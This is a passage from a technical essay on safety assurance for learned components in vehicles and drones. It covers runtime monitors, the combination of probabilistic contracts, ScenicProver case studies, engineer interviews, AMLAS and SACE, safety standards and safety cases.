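Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless their violations share a cause. This exception applies when only one of several assumptions needs to hold, as with redundant sensors. If each of two sensors works with probability 0.9, assuming independence gives a 0.99 probability that at least one works, but the true probability is 0.9 if they always fail together.

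When both assumptions must hold, a shared cause has the opposite effect and makes the product too cautious. The product is 0.81, but the true probability is 0.9 if the violations always coincide. The product is too high only if the violations tend to occur at different times, and then only slightly, because the true probability is at least 0.8. A cause that makes the monitors themselves inaccurate is more dangerous. If two monitors use the same dirty camera, both might report 90% when neither assumption holds.

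Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to climb a hill within a time limit and a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay near a pipeline. They measured how often a monitor gave a safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the product scored 0.82.

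The product lets separate teams build and calibrate their monitors. A method that learned from joint records of both monitors raised the underwater vehicle's score to 0.92 but did slightly worse than the product for the car.

The combined confidence was too inaccurate to use as a probability of safety. In the worst band of confidence values, the product overstated that probability by about 18 percentage points in both simulations. More cautious calibration removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for the final judgment on safety.

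Later work connects these monitors to the rest of the safety argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) includes assumption monitors in the safety case and gives each claim a confidence score that changes during operation. Zheng and colleagues propose generating monitors from verified properties, so that engineers don't have to translate each proof into checks by hand.

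### Whether a brightness threshold detects the conditions that matter

A monitor can enforce the limits of the data as well as the assumptions of a proof. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data requirement that sets the minimum image brightness needed to identify an object. A monitor then checks the average brightness of each image and raises an alarm if it falls below that minimum.

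A monitor that checks image brightness usefully links the monitoring requirements to the data requirements. If the data team tests the network only above the monitor's brightness threshold, the monitor stops the system from relying on the network in darker, untested conditions. But the monitor doesn't control how often each condition above the threshold occurs. If low sun becomes ten times as common in winter, the network's failure rate may rise even though every image is still bright enough.

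Average brightness can also miss changes in the part of the image that matters. A pedestrian who fills 1% of the image can change the average by at most 1% of the brightness scale, even if glare makes them impossible to recognise. Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which keeps the average steady as the light fades and the image becomes noisier. In Li and colleagues' landing example, glare made some landings unsafe in nearly normal light, while others were safe at about half that light.

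The degraded runway images provide more direct evidence. Moderate frosted blur raised the network's error rate from 20.2% to 38.6%. Dario and colleagues' image-property monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejected without the blur. Brightness is one of the four properties it checks, so a monitor that used only the same brightness threshold could not have rejected more of the blurred images.

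The same monitor was too sensitive to a mild change in brightness. It caught 85% of the network's errors on the altered images but rejected 81% of the images, although the network was right on 72% of them.

Before relying on a brightness threshold, engineers should find out what share of the network's errors occur below it. If only 5% do, even a brightness monitor that works perfectly misses the other 95%.

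### Whether a monitor can replace requirements on the network

Some engineers would rely on the monitor alone for safety, with no separate requirements on the learned component. The Simplex proof supports this because it holds for any controller. It would also be convenient, since a team could measure the monitor's miss rate once, in extensive simulation, and keep using that figure while developers retrained the network.

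The objection is that a miss rate describes a monitor and a network together. With Bensalem and colleagues' weighting of inputs, it is

P(missed alarm given error) = frequency of inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm / frequency of inputs on which the network is wrong

Retraining the network changes both the numerator and the denominator, even if the monitor stays the same. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) points out that a network's learning could in theory make the monitor less effective.

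Suppose a monitor catches every error in fog but none that involve a partly hidden pedestrian. These invented figures show the number of errors in 10,000 encounters:

| Network | In fog | Partly hidden pedestrian | Total | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After retraining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Retraining cuts the total number of errors by 70% but doubles the number the monitor misses, so the monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 67%. A team that still used the 10% figure would expect 0.3 undetected errors per 10,000 encounters, but the true number is 2.

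The team therefore still needs requirements on the network, particularly for the kinds of error the monitor can't catch, and has to remeasure the miss rate after each retraining. One engineer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed similarly objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

The objection has less force when the monitor measures the danger directly with a separate, well-understood sensor. A radar that measures the distance to an obstacle doesn't become less accurate when developers retrain the camera's network. But SMIRK uses a network because its radar can't tell which objects are pedestrians. If the radar could override the network and brake for every object on a collision course, the network's missed pedestrians would matter much less, but the car would also brake for objects that aren't pedestrians. To prevent that, the designers would have to rely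 on the network again.

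## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions into one figure

A safety argument for the emergency brake would mix several kinds of evidence. Engineers could prove that the decision program sends its command in time, test the learned detector on simulated encounters, and assume the radar is as accurate as its supplier claims. The safety objective is a single limit on the rate of harmful events, so they have to express all this evidence as probabilities and combine them.

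A contract holds with probability p if a run drawn at random from the stated conditions satisfies it with probability p. A proof that covers every run gives p = 1.

### Adding up the failures

Suppose two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The first fails in a share 1 − p₁ of runs and the second in a share 1 − p₂, so at least one fails in no more than the sum of the two. Therefore

P(both hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

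If two contracts each hold with probability 99%, the probability that both hold is at least 98%. This is true even if the failures aren't independent, and no higher minimum can be guaranteed without more information. For example, if the camera fails in 1% of runs, all in low sun, and the brakes fall short in a different 1%, all on wet roads, both contracts hold in exactly 98% of runs.

The losses add up as the number of parts grows. Twenty parts at 99% each give a guarantee of only 80%. The true figure depends on how the failures overlap:

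| How the failures of 20 parts overlap | All 20 contracts hold |
|---|---|
| No two parts ever fail in the same run | 80% |
| The parts fail independently | 81.8% |
| All the parts fail in the same runs | 99% |

Dropping the independence assumption therefore changes the result by less than two percentage points in this example. At the failure rates in a typical safety objective, the difference is negligible. Twenty parts that each fail with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ give a total failure probability of 10⁻⁸ whether engineers add the failure probabilities or multiply the success probabilities. With redundant parts, however, engineers cannot claim any benefit from a second channel without some assumption about how often both fail together.

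Under the definition, a run in which a contract's assumption fails counts as satisfying the contract, so the domain assumptions need their own probabilities. Suppose the simplified brake's three contracts each hold with probability 99.9%, which gives 99.7% for all three. If the road is dry and the light clear in only 90% of approaches, the car is guaranteed to stop in time in only 89.7% of them.

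### When engineers can multiply instead

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, proved that if two components meet their contracts with probabilities β₁ and β₂, the pair meets the combined contract with probability at least β₁ × β₂. Each contract states a probability distribution for some of the component's inputs and lets the others take any value. A customer can then ask a supplier for a component that meets its guarantee in, say, 90% of runs.

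The rule applies only if the two contracts have separate random inputs and neither component controls the other's random inputs. The brake would violate this condition if the sensing and braking contracts both treated the weather as a random input, because the same rain dims the image and wets the road.

Another route to the product is to demand more of each component. Hampus and Nyberg (2024), in *Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications*, require a component to meet its probability for every input that its contract allows, and not merely on average. Their example is a power supply with a backup:

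- **Main supply.** It fails within the first 6 hours with probability at most 30%.
- **Backup.** If the main supply fails after at least 3 hours, the backup takes over for at least 2 hours with probability at least 80%.
- **Whole system.** Power is continuous for the first 7 hours with probability above 45%.

The main supply lasts 6 hours with probability at least 70%, and the backup can then cover the seventh hour. If the backup has an 80% chance of working no matter when the main supply fails, the system works with probability at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If the 80% is only an average over failure times, the backup might work more often after early failures, when two more hours aren't enough, and less often after late ones. The guarantee then drops to the sum rule's 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 50%.

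Hampus and Nyberg check such decompositions automatically. Their algorithm lists every sequence of events that the specifications distinguish and represents the probability of each as a variable. It writes the component specifications and the negation of the system specification as linear inequalities. If the inequalities have no solution, the component specifications imply the system specification. The algorithm uses only averages, so it could confirm the 45% here but would return "unknown" for a target of 52%, although 52% is also guaranteed.

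Testers can usually measure only the average performance of a learned component. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians in a test set may find far fewer at dusk, so it doesn't meet the stricter kind of contract, and the sum rule is the safe one to use.

In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, Hampus and Nyberg extend the approach to quantities that vary continuously. They provide rules for deriving a system's contract from its components' contracts, and illustrate the rules with an emergency brake.

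### Measuring how failures coincide

Engineers can improve on the sum rule by running the parts together and recording which ones fail in the same run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that pass work to each other. In its main experiment of 18,000 tasks, two agents running on the same model both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one of them failed.

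If both agents have to succeed, this overlap reduces the share of tasks that fail. Suppose each agent fails in 10% of tasks. The sum rule gives an upper limit of 20% for tasks with at least one failure, but with a 90% overlap the true share is about 10.5%. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, the same overlap means it misses nearly all of them.

The sum rule gives no guarantee once the parts' average reliability falls to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of parts. For four parts, that is 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore consider every combination of passes and failures (16 for four parts). They search for the probabilities of these combinations that make the whole system least reliable while still agreeing with the measured rates, allowing for sampling error. For one four-stage system, measuring fourteen rates instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability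 from 24.6% to 41.2%.

They also warn against the popular shortcut of fitting a standard statistical model of how failures depend on each other. More data reduce the sampling error but not the error from choosing the wrong model, so if the model is wrong, the calculated interval narrows around a wrong value and eventually excludes the true one.

### Confidence as a separate quantity

A reliability figure that comes from tests has a confidence level. A testing method has 99.9% confidence if, over many repetitions, at least 99.9% of the lower bounds it produces are correct. Engineers can claim higher reliability from the same tests if they accept lower confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, they can claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, or 99.77% reliability with 99.9% confidence.

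If two bounds each have 99.9% confidence and their evidence was gathered independently, both are correct with confidence 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. The sum rule also applies to confidence, and it gives 0.999 + 0.999 − 1 = 99.8% without assuming anything about how the tests relate. The two figures differ by one in a million, and the difference becomes large only with many weak bounds. For example, twenty bounds at 95% confidence give a joint confidence of about 36% if they are independent, but 0% by the sum rule.

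If two contracts are tested on the same simulated runs, engineers can add the doubts left by the two tests, where a bound with 99.9% confidence leaves a doubt of 0.1%. A flaw in the simulator is much more serious. If its rain is too light, the detector's bound and the monitor's bound may both be correct for the simulator but wrong for the road. Adding the doubts does not correct for this, because 99.9% confidence covers only bad luck in drawing the runs. Systematic labelling mistakes in a shared data set have the same effect.

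Someone therefore has to judge how likely the simulator is to be misleading. If confidence is treated as a degree of belief, 5% doubt about the simulator and 0.2% from the two bounds give an overall confidence of at least 94.8%.

Suppose engineers are 99.9% confident that a failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour and want to express this as a single figure. They know nothing about the rate in the remaining 0.1% of cases, so they can only say that the overall chance of failure in an hour is at most about 10⁻³. To keep the 10⁻⁸, they would have to reduce the 0.1% doubt to that level as well. Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations differ too much in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". They want each system-level claim to come with the evidence and assumptions it depends on, and they list how to combine such evidence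 in a principled way as an open problem in the field.

### How ScenicProver combines the evidence

Vin and colleagues built a tool, ScenicProver, that does the bookkeeping. They first posted the work in November 2025 and have since revised it. The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random simulated scenes, and it accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

| Evidence | Probability | Confidence |
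|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests | A lower bound calculated from the passes and failures | Chosen by the user |
| A proof | 1 if the proof checker Lean accepts it, otherwise 0 | 100% |
| An assumption | Supplied by the user | Supplied by the user |

When the tool combines two components' contracts, it calculates the combined probability as p₁ + p₂ − 1 and multiplies the confidences. Multiplying the confidences assumes that the evidence is independent, but the tool can use one simulated run as evidence for several contracts. At 99.9% confidence, this makes no practical difference.

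Its main new idea is the weak merge, which joins two contracts for the same component that cover different conditions. Suppose engineers have proved that a sensor is accurate in dry weather and have tested it in the wet. If A₁ stands for dry weather, the merged contract holds with probability at least

p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁))

The merge is "weak" because the resulting contract ensures only that at least one of the two guarantees holds. The merge loses nothing if both contracts have the same guarantee, as they do in the brake study.

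The tool draws random scenes and checks the starting conditions of each. If the proved contract covers a scene, the tool counts it as a pass without simulating it. It simulates only the other scenes, then prints a safety case that traces the final figure back to every test, proof and assumption.

### The emergency-brake study

The car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so the median must be too. These conditions covered 35% of the scenes, and the tool tested the perception system in the other 65%.

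The other parts needed no simulation. A Lean proof showed that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. Vin and colleagues assumed that the speedometer is exact and that full braking slows the car as expected with probability 99%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool guaranteed the safe distance with probability 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for the baseline, both at 99.8% confidence. The sum rule produces both figures:

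- **With the sensor guarantees.** 95.59% for perception + 99% for the brakes − 100% = 94.59%
- **Baseline.** 92.55% for perception + 99% for the brakes − 100% = 91.55%

Vin and colleagues' published safety case shows that the baseline tested only perception and assumed the same 99% for the brakes, although they describe it as testing the whole system. Testing the whole car might have given a better figure, because a single reading that is 0.2 m out breaks the perception contract even if the car keeps its distance.

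The published counts raise a more serious question, which Vin and colleagues don't discuss:

| | Baseline | With the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Passes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Failure rate | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Both failure rates estimate how often perception breaks its contract across all the scenes, so they should be close. If the sensors always met their guarantees, the baseline should have had about 128 failures instead of 220. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes broke their guarantees in the conditions the tool skipped, in which case the 94.59% depends on a false premise. Or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

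With 128 failures, the baseline would have reached about 94.4%. The testing that the tool saved therefore accounts for only about 0.2 of the three percentage points.

### The drone study

The second study gives a cleaner comparison. A simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind and must stay more than 1 m from both the wall and the floor. It must also move closer whenever it is far enough away, so it can't meet the contract by hovering at a distance.

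The drone estimates its position by satellite navigation and by a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assumed that each estimate is accurate to within 0.3 m under its rated condition, which is good reception for satellite navigation and wind of at most 6 m/s for the camera and motion sensors. They also assumed that the drone follows its commands closely enough in moderate wind. Lean proofs covered the controllers and the filter that combines the estimates. All the rated conditions held in 53% of the scenes, which left 47% to simulate.

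This time the baseline tested the whole system. In eight hours it completed 1,752 flights without a failure, which gives a bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. In the same time, the tool simulated 1,738 flights outside the rated conditions, also without a failure. It counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because the proof covered them, and the total of 3,718 gives a bound of 99.81%.

Decomposition thus cut the permitted failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19% for the same amount of testing. But this gain depends on three assumed contracts being practically perfect: one for each of the two position estimates and one for the drone's response to commands. If each failed in more than about 0.13% of flights under its rated conditions, the sum rule would eliminate the gain. Showing with 99.9% confidence that even one contract fails less often than that would take about 5,300 test flights without a failure,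 more than either analysis counted.

### The distance to a real safety objective

Even if the drone made only one such flight an hour, a failure rate of 0.19% would be about 190,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. The braking system cannot get near that limit, however long the simulation runs, because the 99% assumed for its brakes already allows one failure in 100 runs.

The weak merge can't close a gap of this size by itself. Its failure bound is roughly proportional to the share of scenes that still need testing, so skipping 53% of scenes about halves the bound. A thousandfold reduction would require trustworthy guarantees for 99.9% of scenes. Suppliers are least likely to give guarantees for rare and difficult conditions, which most need evidence.

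At the drone study's pace, bounding the probability of failure at 10⁻⁸ per flight would take about 320 million simulated flights without a failure, or 1.5 million hours of simulation. A thousand computers could finish this in about two months. But the bound would apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The two-part guarantee that Peper and colleagues propose could quantify part of that gap, but the new data it needs are far too scarce to reduce the doubt to 10⁻⁸.

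Neither study includes a real learned component. The brake's camera is supposed to use machine learning, but in the simulation it reports the true distance plus a little random noise. Testing a real network with this method would require a simulator that produces realistic images.

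## Separate teams, standards and the overall safety case

ScenicProver can combine contracts because one group of researchers wrote them all. In industry, different teams, often at different companies, usually choose the training images, train the network, design the monitor and build the rest of the car. Each team can meet its own requirements without anyone checking whether all the teams' requirements together imply the safety objective.

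### What engineers report about dividing the work

For a study published in 2023 and extended in 2024, Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they specify training data and runtime monitors. Eight worked for five companies, in telecommunications, car making, automated driving, industrial cameras and deep-learning software. The other two were academics who had worked on machine learning in industry. Their difficulties fell into 17 challenges in six groups:

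| Group | Challenges | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Little insight into the network | 3 | Engineers can't see inside a supplier's network or predict how it fails |
| No clear conditions for monitors to check | 2 | Nobody knows what confidence score is high enough |
| No guidelines for selecting data | 4 | Teams select data by habit and can't tell when it is varied enough |
| Cost of monitoring | 3 | Monitors take up scarce computing power and reject some correct results |
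| Unclear operating conditions | 2 | Teams don't know which conditions the data must cover |
| Unsuitable safety standards | 3 | ISO 26262 has failure rates for hardware but not for software |

Data selection often had little connection to the system's requirements. Four interviewees had no guidelines for it, and six lacked requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One developer had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and didn't know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. To answer, a data team needs people outside the team to tell it how often each condition occurs on the road and what failure rate the rest of the system can tolerate in it.

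Four interviewees could treat the network only as a black box. One blamed a supplier that wouldn't share the details, and Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid such restrictions. But the same interviewee called the network a black box in itself, so disclosure might not help much. Contracts are also supposed to let a supplier keep its methods private. A car maker can do without the network's internal values if the supplier states how often the network fails in each condition and how long its errors last. The car maker must also be able to run the network with the monitor to find out which errors the monitor misses.

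Because the standards didn't fit neural networks, companies often placed the safety requirements on a conventional monitor instead. Engineers then have to show that the network, which has no safety rating, can't interfere with the monitor, and fit the monitor into a car computer with little power to spare. One interviewee objected to relying on the monitor alone.

Ten interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Contacts at the companies helped choose the interviewees, and Heyn and colleagues inferred the links between challenges from the wording of the answers. The complaints about standards were also made before ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024.

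Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, drew on a larger sample of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. In 13 of the organisations, one team built the model and others later built a product around it. In another 13, the product came first. Either way, the model's developers rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. In one organisation, the two teams made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late in the project. A written contract could have exposed the mismatch earlier.

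Often no team took responsibility for testing the complete product. Several model teams considered their work done once they had delivered a model with a measured accuracy, and several product teams had no plan for testing the whole product. Some companies gave the task to a testing department with no experience of learned components. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their product performed in use.

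Most of these products were not safety-critical, and Nahar and colleagues often heard from only one person per organisation. Companies that make brakes or aircraft probably test whole systems more thoroughly. Still, the pattern resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of AI agents.

### What the top of a safety case should contain

The missing argument can go in a safety case. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that Paterson and colleagues use for their guidance. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how the claim splits into smaller ones. Contexts and assumptions state the conditions the argument relies on, justifications give reasons for its choices, and solutions are the evidence for the lowest-level claims.

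For the emergency brake, the obvious strategy is to split the safety objective into one claim each for architecture, data and monitoring. This matches the teams but makes it hard to see whether the claims are enough. It is better to split the objective by the ways in which harm can happen, and then ask which team controls each one. A first attempt might be

n × ((m + r) × d + b) + g ≤ λ

The symbols mean the following:

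- **n** is the number of encounters per hour in which the car is about to hit a pedestrian.
- **m** is the share of these in which the network misses the pedestrian.
- **r** is the share in which the monitor rejects a correct detection.
- **d** is the probability that the driver then fails to prevent the collision.
- **b** is the share in which the car brakes but still hits the pedestrian.
- **g** is the number of times per hour that the car brakes hard for nobody.

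The data team influences m, the monitoring team r, and the architecture team b. The network and the monitor together determine g. None of the three teams controls n or d, so these are domain assumptions. Somebody has to measure both, and d has to be measured in the situations where the brake fails. For example, low sun that blinds the camera may also dazzle the driver, which would make d higher than in ordinary driving.

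The formula also shows where more work would help. On SMIRK's verification images, the anomaly detector caused most of the misses. Even if the data team eliminated all the pedestrian detector's own misses, the total would fall by only about 6%.

In the notation, an arrow from a claim to its subclaims means "supported by", which is weaker than "implied by". The argument that the subclaims are jointly sufficient therefore has to go in the justification for the strategy. For the brake, this justification must show that the formula includes every route to harm and that the teams measured their figures under the same mix of conditions.

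### What AMLAS takes as given

The AMLAS guidance builds a safety case for a learned component in six stages:

| Stage | What the developers argue |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in a stated system and environment |
| 2. Requirements | Targets for the model's performance and robustness properly express those safety requirements |
| 3. Data | The data requirements are sufficient, and the data meet them |
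| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method was suitable, and the model passes the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept from the developers |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements in the real system, and someone deals with any assumptions that fail |

The system's safety requirements are an input to stage 1. The argument at that stage rests on an explicit assumption that the system's safety process has correctly identified the component's requirements. If those requirements did not account for the driver's inattention, for example, the developers could complete all six stages and still have an unsafe brake.

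Paterson and colleagues describe a case in which this assumption failed. After a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer went into clinical use, a new hazard appeared in which the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included it, so the developers had to go back to stage 1.

In Stage 2, developers must show that the targets for the model are a valid translation of the safety requirements, which is a small proof of joint sufficiency. Paterson and colleagues name two common checks. Experts can review the targets, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and observe whether it is safe.

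Such a simulation tests whether the component targets imply the system safety objective, and engineers can run it before they have trained any network. But it has to include the worst component that the targets allow. For example, the stop-sign detector must be right in 95% of frames. A simulated detector that misses a random 5% of frames meets this target and almost never misses a sign for long. If the target is an average over all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame can also meet it. Engineers who simulated only the first detector would conclude that the target was sufficient.

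In the stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues, the derivation starts from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver. Engineers then need the number of signs on those roads, the camera's frame rate, the number of frames the car needs and its braking distance. The published example gives no figures for any of these, so readers can't check how they lead to 95%. Paterson and colleagues also list as an open question how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

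### What system-level guidance adds

AMLAS covers only the component, and Paterson and colleagues say engineers have to combine it with guidance for the whole system. One option is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), also from the University of York. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects AMLAS and SACE. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

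Their structure has an ethical argument at the top, which weighs safety against benefits, fairness and people's autonomy. Below it is a system argument, based on SACE, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. This argument has two parts, covering safety within the intended operating conditions and outside them. Engineers identify hazards, derive requirements to control them, and pass these requirements down level by level to the component. AMLAS then provides the argument for a model with a specific purpose, and a separate module covers general-purpose models.

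SACE therefore supplies the requirements that AMLAS takes as given. It also attaches confidence arguments to important points in the safety case. For example, engineers must explain why they believe they have found all the hazardous scenarios.

The structure doesn't guarantee that each split is complete. Habli and colleagues give the example of a wildfire-detection satellite. To prevent the emergency services from missing a fire, the system must locate fires to within 200 metres, report them within three hours of their start, and identify 95% of those that its instrument captures. Read strictly, the three-hour rule covers every fire and conflicts with the permission to miss 5%. If it covers only fires that the system detects, no requirement limits how many go unseen under cloud or between the satellite's passes. Someone has to check the three requirements together to notice either problem.

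### Who must show joint sufficiency under standards and laws

The main rules divide the work differently:

| Rules | Subject | Closest duty to showing joint sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Engineers check the safety concept against the safety goals and validate those goals in the vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from functions that work as designed but perform inadequately, or that people foreseeably misuse | The maker judges whether the remaining risk from the whole function is acceptable |
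| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | The maker argues that the AI system meets the safety requirements assigned to it |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The provider judges whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable |
| UN rules of 2026 | Vehicles that drive themselves | The maker's safety case covers the entire driving task |

A network's failure to detect a pedestrian in fog falls mainly under ISO 21448, because the network hasn't malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. Dividing the work between the two standards is practical, but some accidents involve both kinds of cause. A few dead pixels in a camera may be harmless in good light and yet make the network miss pedestrians in low sun. The brake's safety objective limits the total rate of harm, whatever its cause, so somebody has to divide λ between the two analyses and consider causes that combine.

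Of the three standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring joint sufficiency, because its final judgement covers the whole function, including scenarios nobody has identified yet. ISO/PAS 8800, like AMLAS, starts from requirements that engineers derived at a higher level.

The EU AI Act has separate articles on risk management, data, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for several of these topics, so a company could easily give each to a different team. The risk management article partly links the topics by requiring the provider to consider how the requirements interact and to make sure that the overall remaining risk is acceptable. But the Act sets no numerical limit on that risk, and it doesn't require an argument that the measures on data, oversight and accuracy are together enough to make it acceptable.

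These duties don't apply directly to the emergency brake, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds AI rules to those laws. For other systems, under the 2024 text, the duties were to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

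The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the global technical regulation, which requires makers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to provide a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and to keep monitoring vehicles after deployment.

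Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report from GlobalAutoRegs. The safety case requirement is the clearest duty to show joint sufficiency among the five sets of rules, because a maker can't satisfy it with arguments about separate parts. Its effect will depend on whether the authorities look for gaps in the arguments they receive. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

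A brake that assists a human driver falls outside these rules. UN Regulation 152 sets pass/fail tests for emergency brakes in cars. These tests usefully examine the whole car, but they include too few runs to establish a low failure rate.

### Shared views, shared requirements and a single owner

One proposed remedy is to record how the teams' decisions depend on each other. *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione, 2022) presents a framework for this, developed in VEDLIoT, a European research project on deep learning in connected devices. The framework is a grid of architecture views, each of which describes the system in terms of one concern, such as hardware, training data or safety. The grid has a column for each concern and four rows that run from early analysis to operation.

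Engineers define correspondences between views in the same row, and each correspondence must have a counterpart in the row below. The views are consistent if engineers can move from any view to any other and still find a description of the same system.

The main example is an emergency brake that must not brake unintentionally. The engineers use separate detectors for camera and lidar, on separate processors, to reduce the rating each part needs. Years later, somebody wants to replace the two processors with a single, more powerful one. The correspondence between the hardware view and the safety view shows them that the two detectors had to be independent.

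This would help with forgotten dependencies, but consistent views can all contain the same mistake. In another part of the example, the camera's position determines the minimum height of a person the brake must detect, such as 1 metre. The data team can then select images to match. The views would be consistent, but the brake would not be required to detect most three-year-olds, because they are shorter than 1 metre.

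The evidence for the framework consists of interviews with four developers, one from each project that used it. All found it helpful to treat qualities such as safety explicitly. One reported that the framework better linked the operating conditions, the hardware, the network and the training data, and so reduced the need to create data in a laboratory. One found it hard to know where to start, and all wanted software support. The researchers had taken part in the design meetings, and they didn't measure whether the framework prevented any dangerous interactions.

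Another remedy is to place safety requirements on the network and the monitor together. Heyn and colleagues expect this to allow lighter monitors that interfere less with the network. Of the six specialists they surveyed, mostly in requirements engineering and safety, three agreed with the recommendation and three were neutral. A joint requirement could be that the network errs without an alarm in at most one of 100,000 encounters. Both teams would be responsible for that figure, and a change to either part would require measuring it again.

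Somebody also needs to be responsible for the top-level argument. For the brake, this person would maintain the formula, obtain figures for n and d, and have the authority to change any team's requirements. The best evidence for this comes from the safety leads in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents. Evidence about people is weaker, but Nahar and colleagues saw benefits from managers who understood both software engineering and machine learning. In the two organisations that developed model and product in parallel, involving data scientists early helped the teams discard unrealistic requirements.

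### Whether a safety case tests the argument or only records it

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Regulators were to set goals, and companies were to show how they had met them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had left more than 40% of its hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and nobody used the safety case to find out whether it was.

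Critics, including Leveson, also point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they help. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may also look for supporting evidence and overlook counterexamples.

Supporters of the method reply that reviewers should search for doubts systematically. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed a version called eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list possible reasons to reject the argument and try to eliminate each one. The doubts, which they call defeaters, can have different targets:

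- **The claim.** Records from test cars might show that the brake hits pedestrians more often than λ allows.
- **The evidence.** The people who labelled the test images might have overlooked pedestrians, so the measured miss rate would be too low.
- **The inference.** The evidence might be correct and every subclaim true, yet the main claim could still be false.

Doubts about the inference are doubts about whether the subclaims together are enough to establish the main claim. Reviewers can look for gaps in the inference by trying, for each split in the safety case, to describe a situation in which all the subclaims hold but the main claim fails. The man carrying plywood is an example for the brake's original three requirements. The brake's formula has a similar gap because it leaves out pedestrians whom the radar never reports. The camera component receives no image of these pedestrians,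 so they count as misses for neither the network nor the monitor.

Under Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, anyone who splits a claim in a safety case must add another claim to explain why the parts are enough. Reviewers can then challenge that claim directly.

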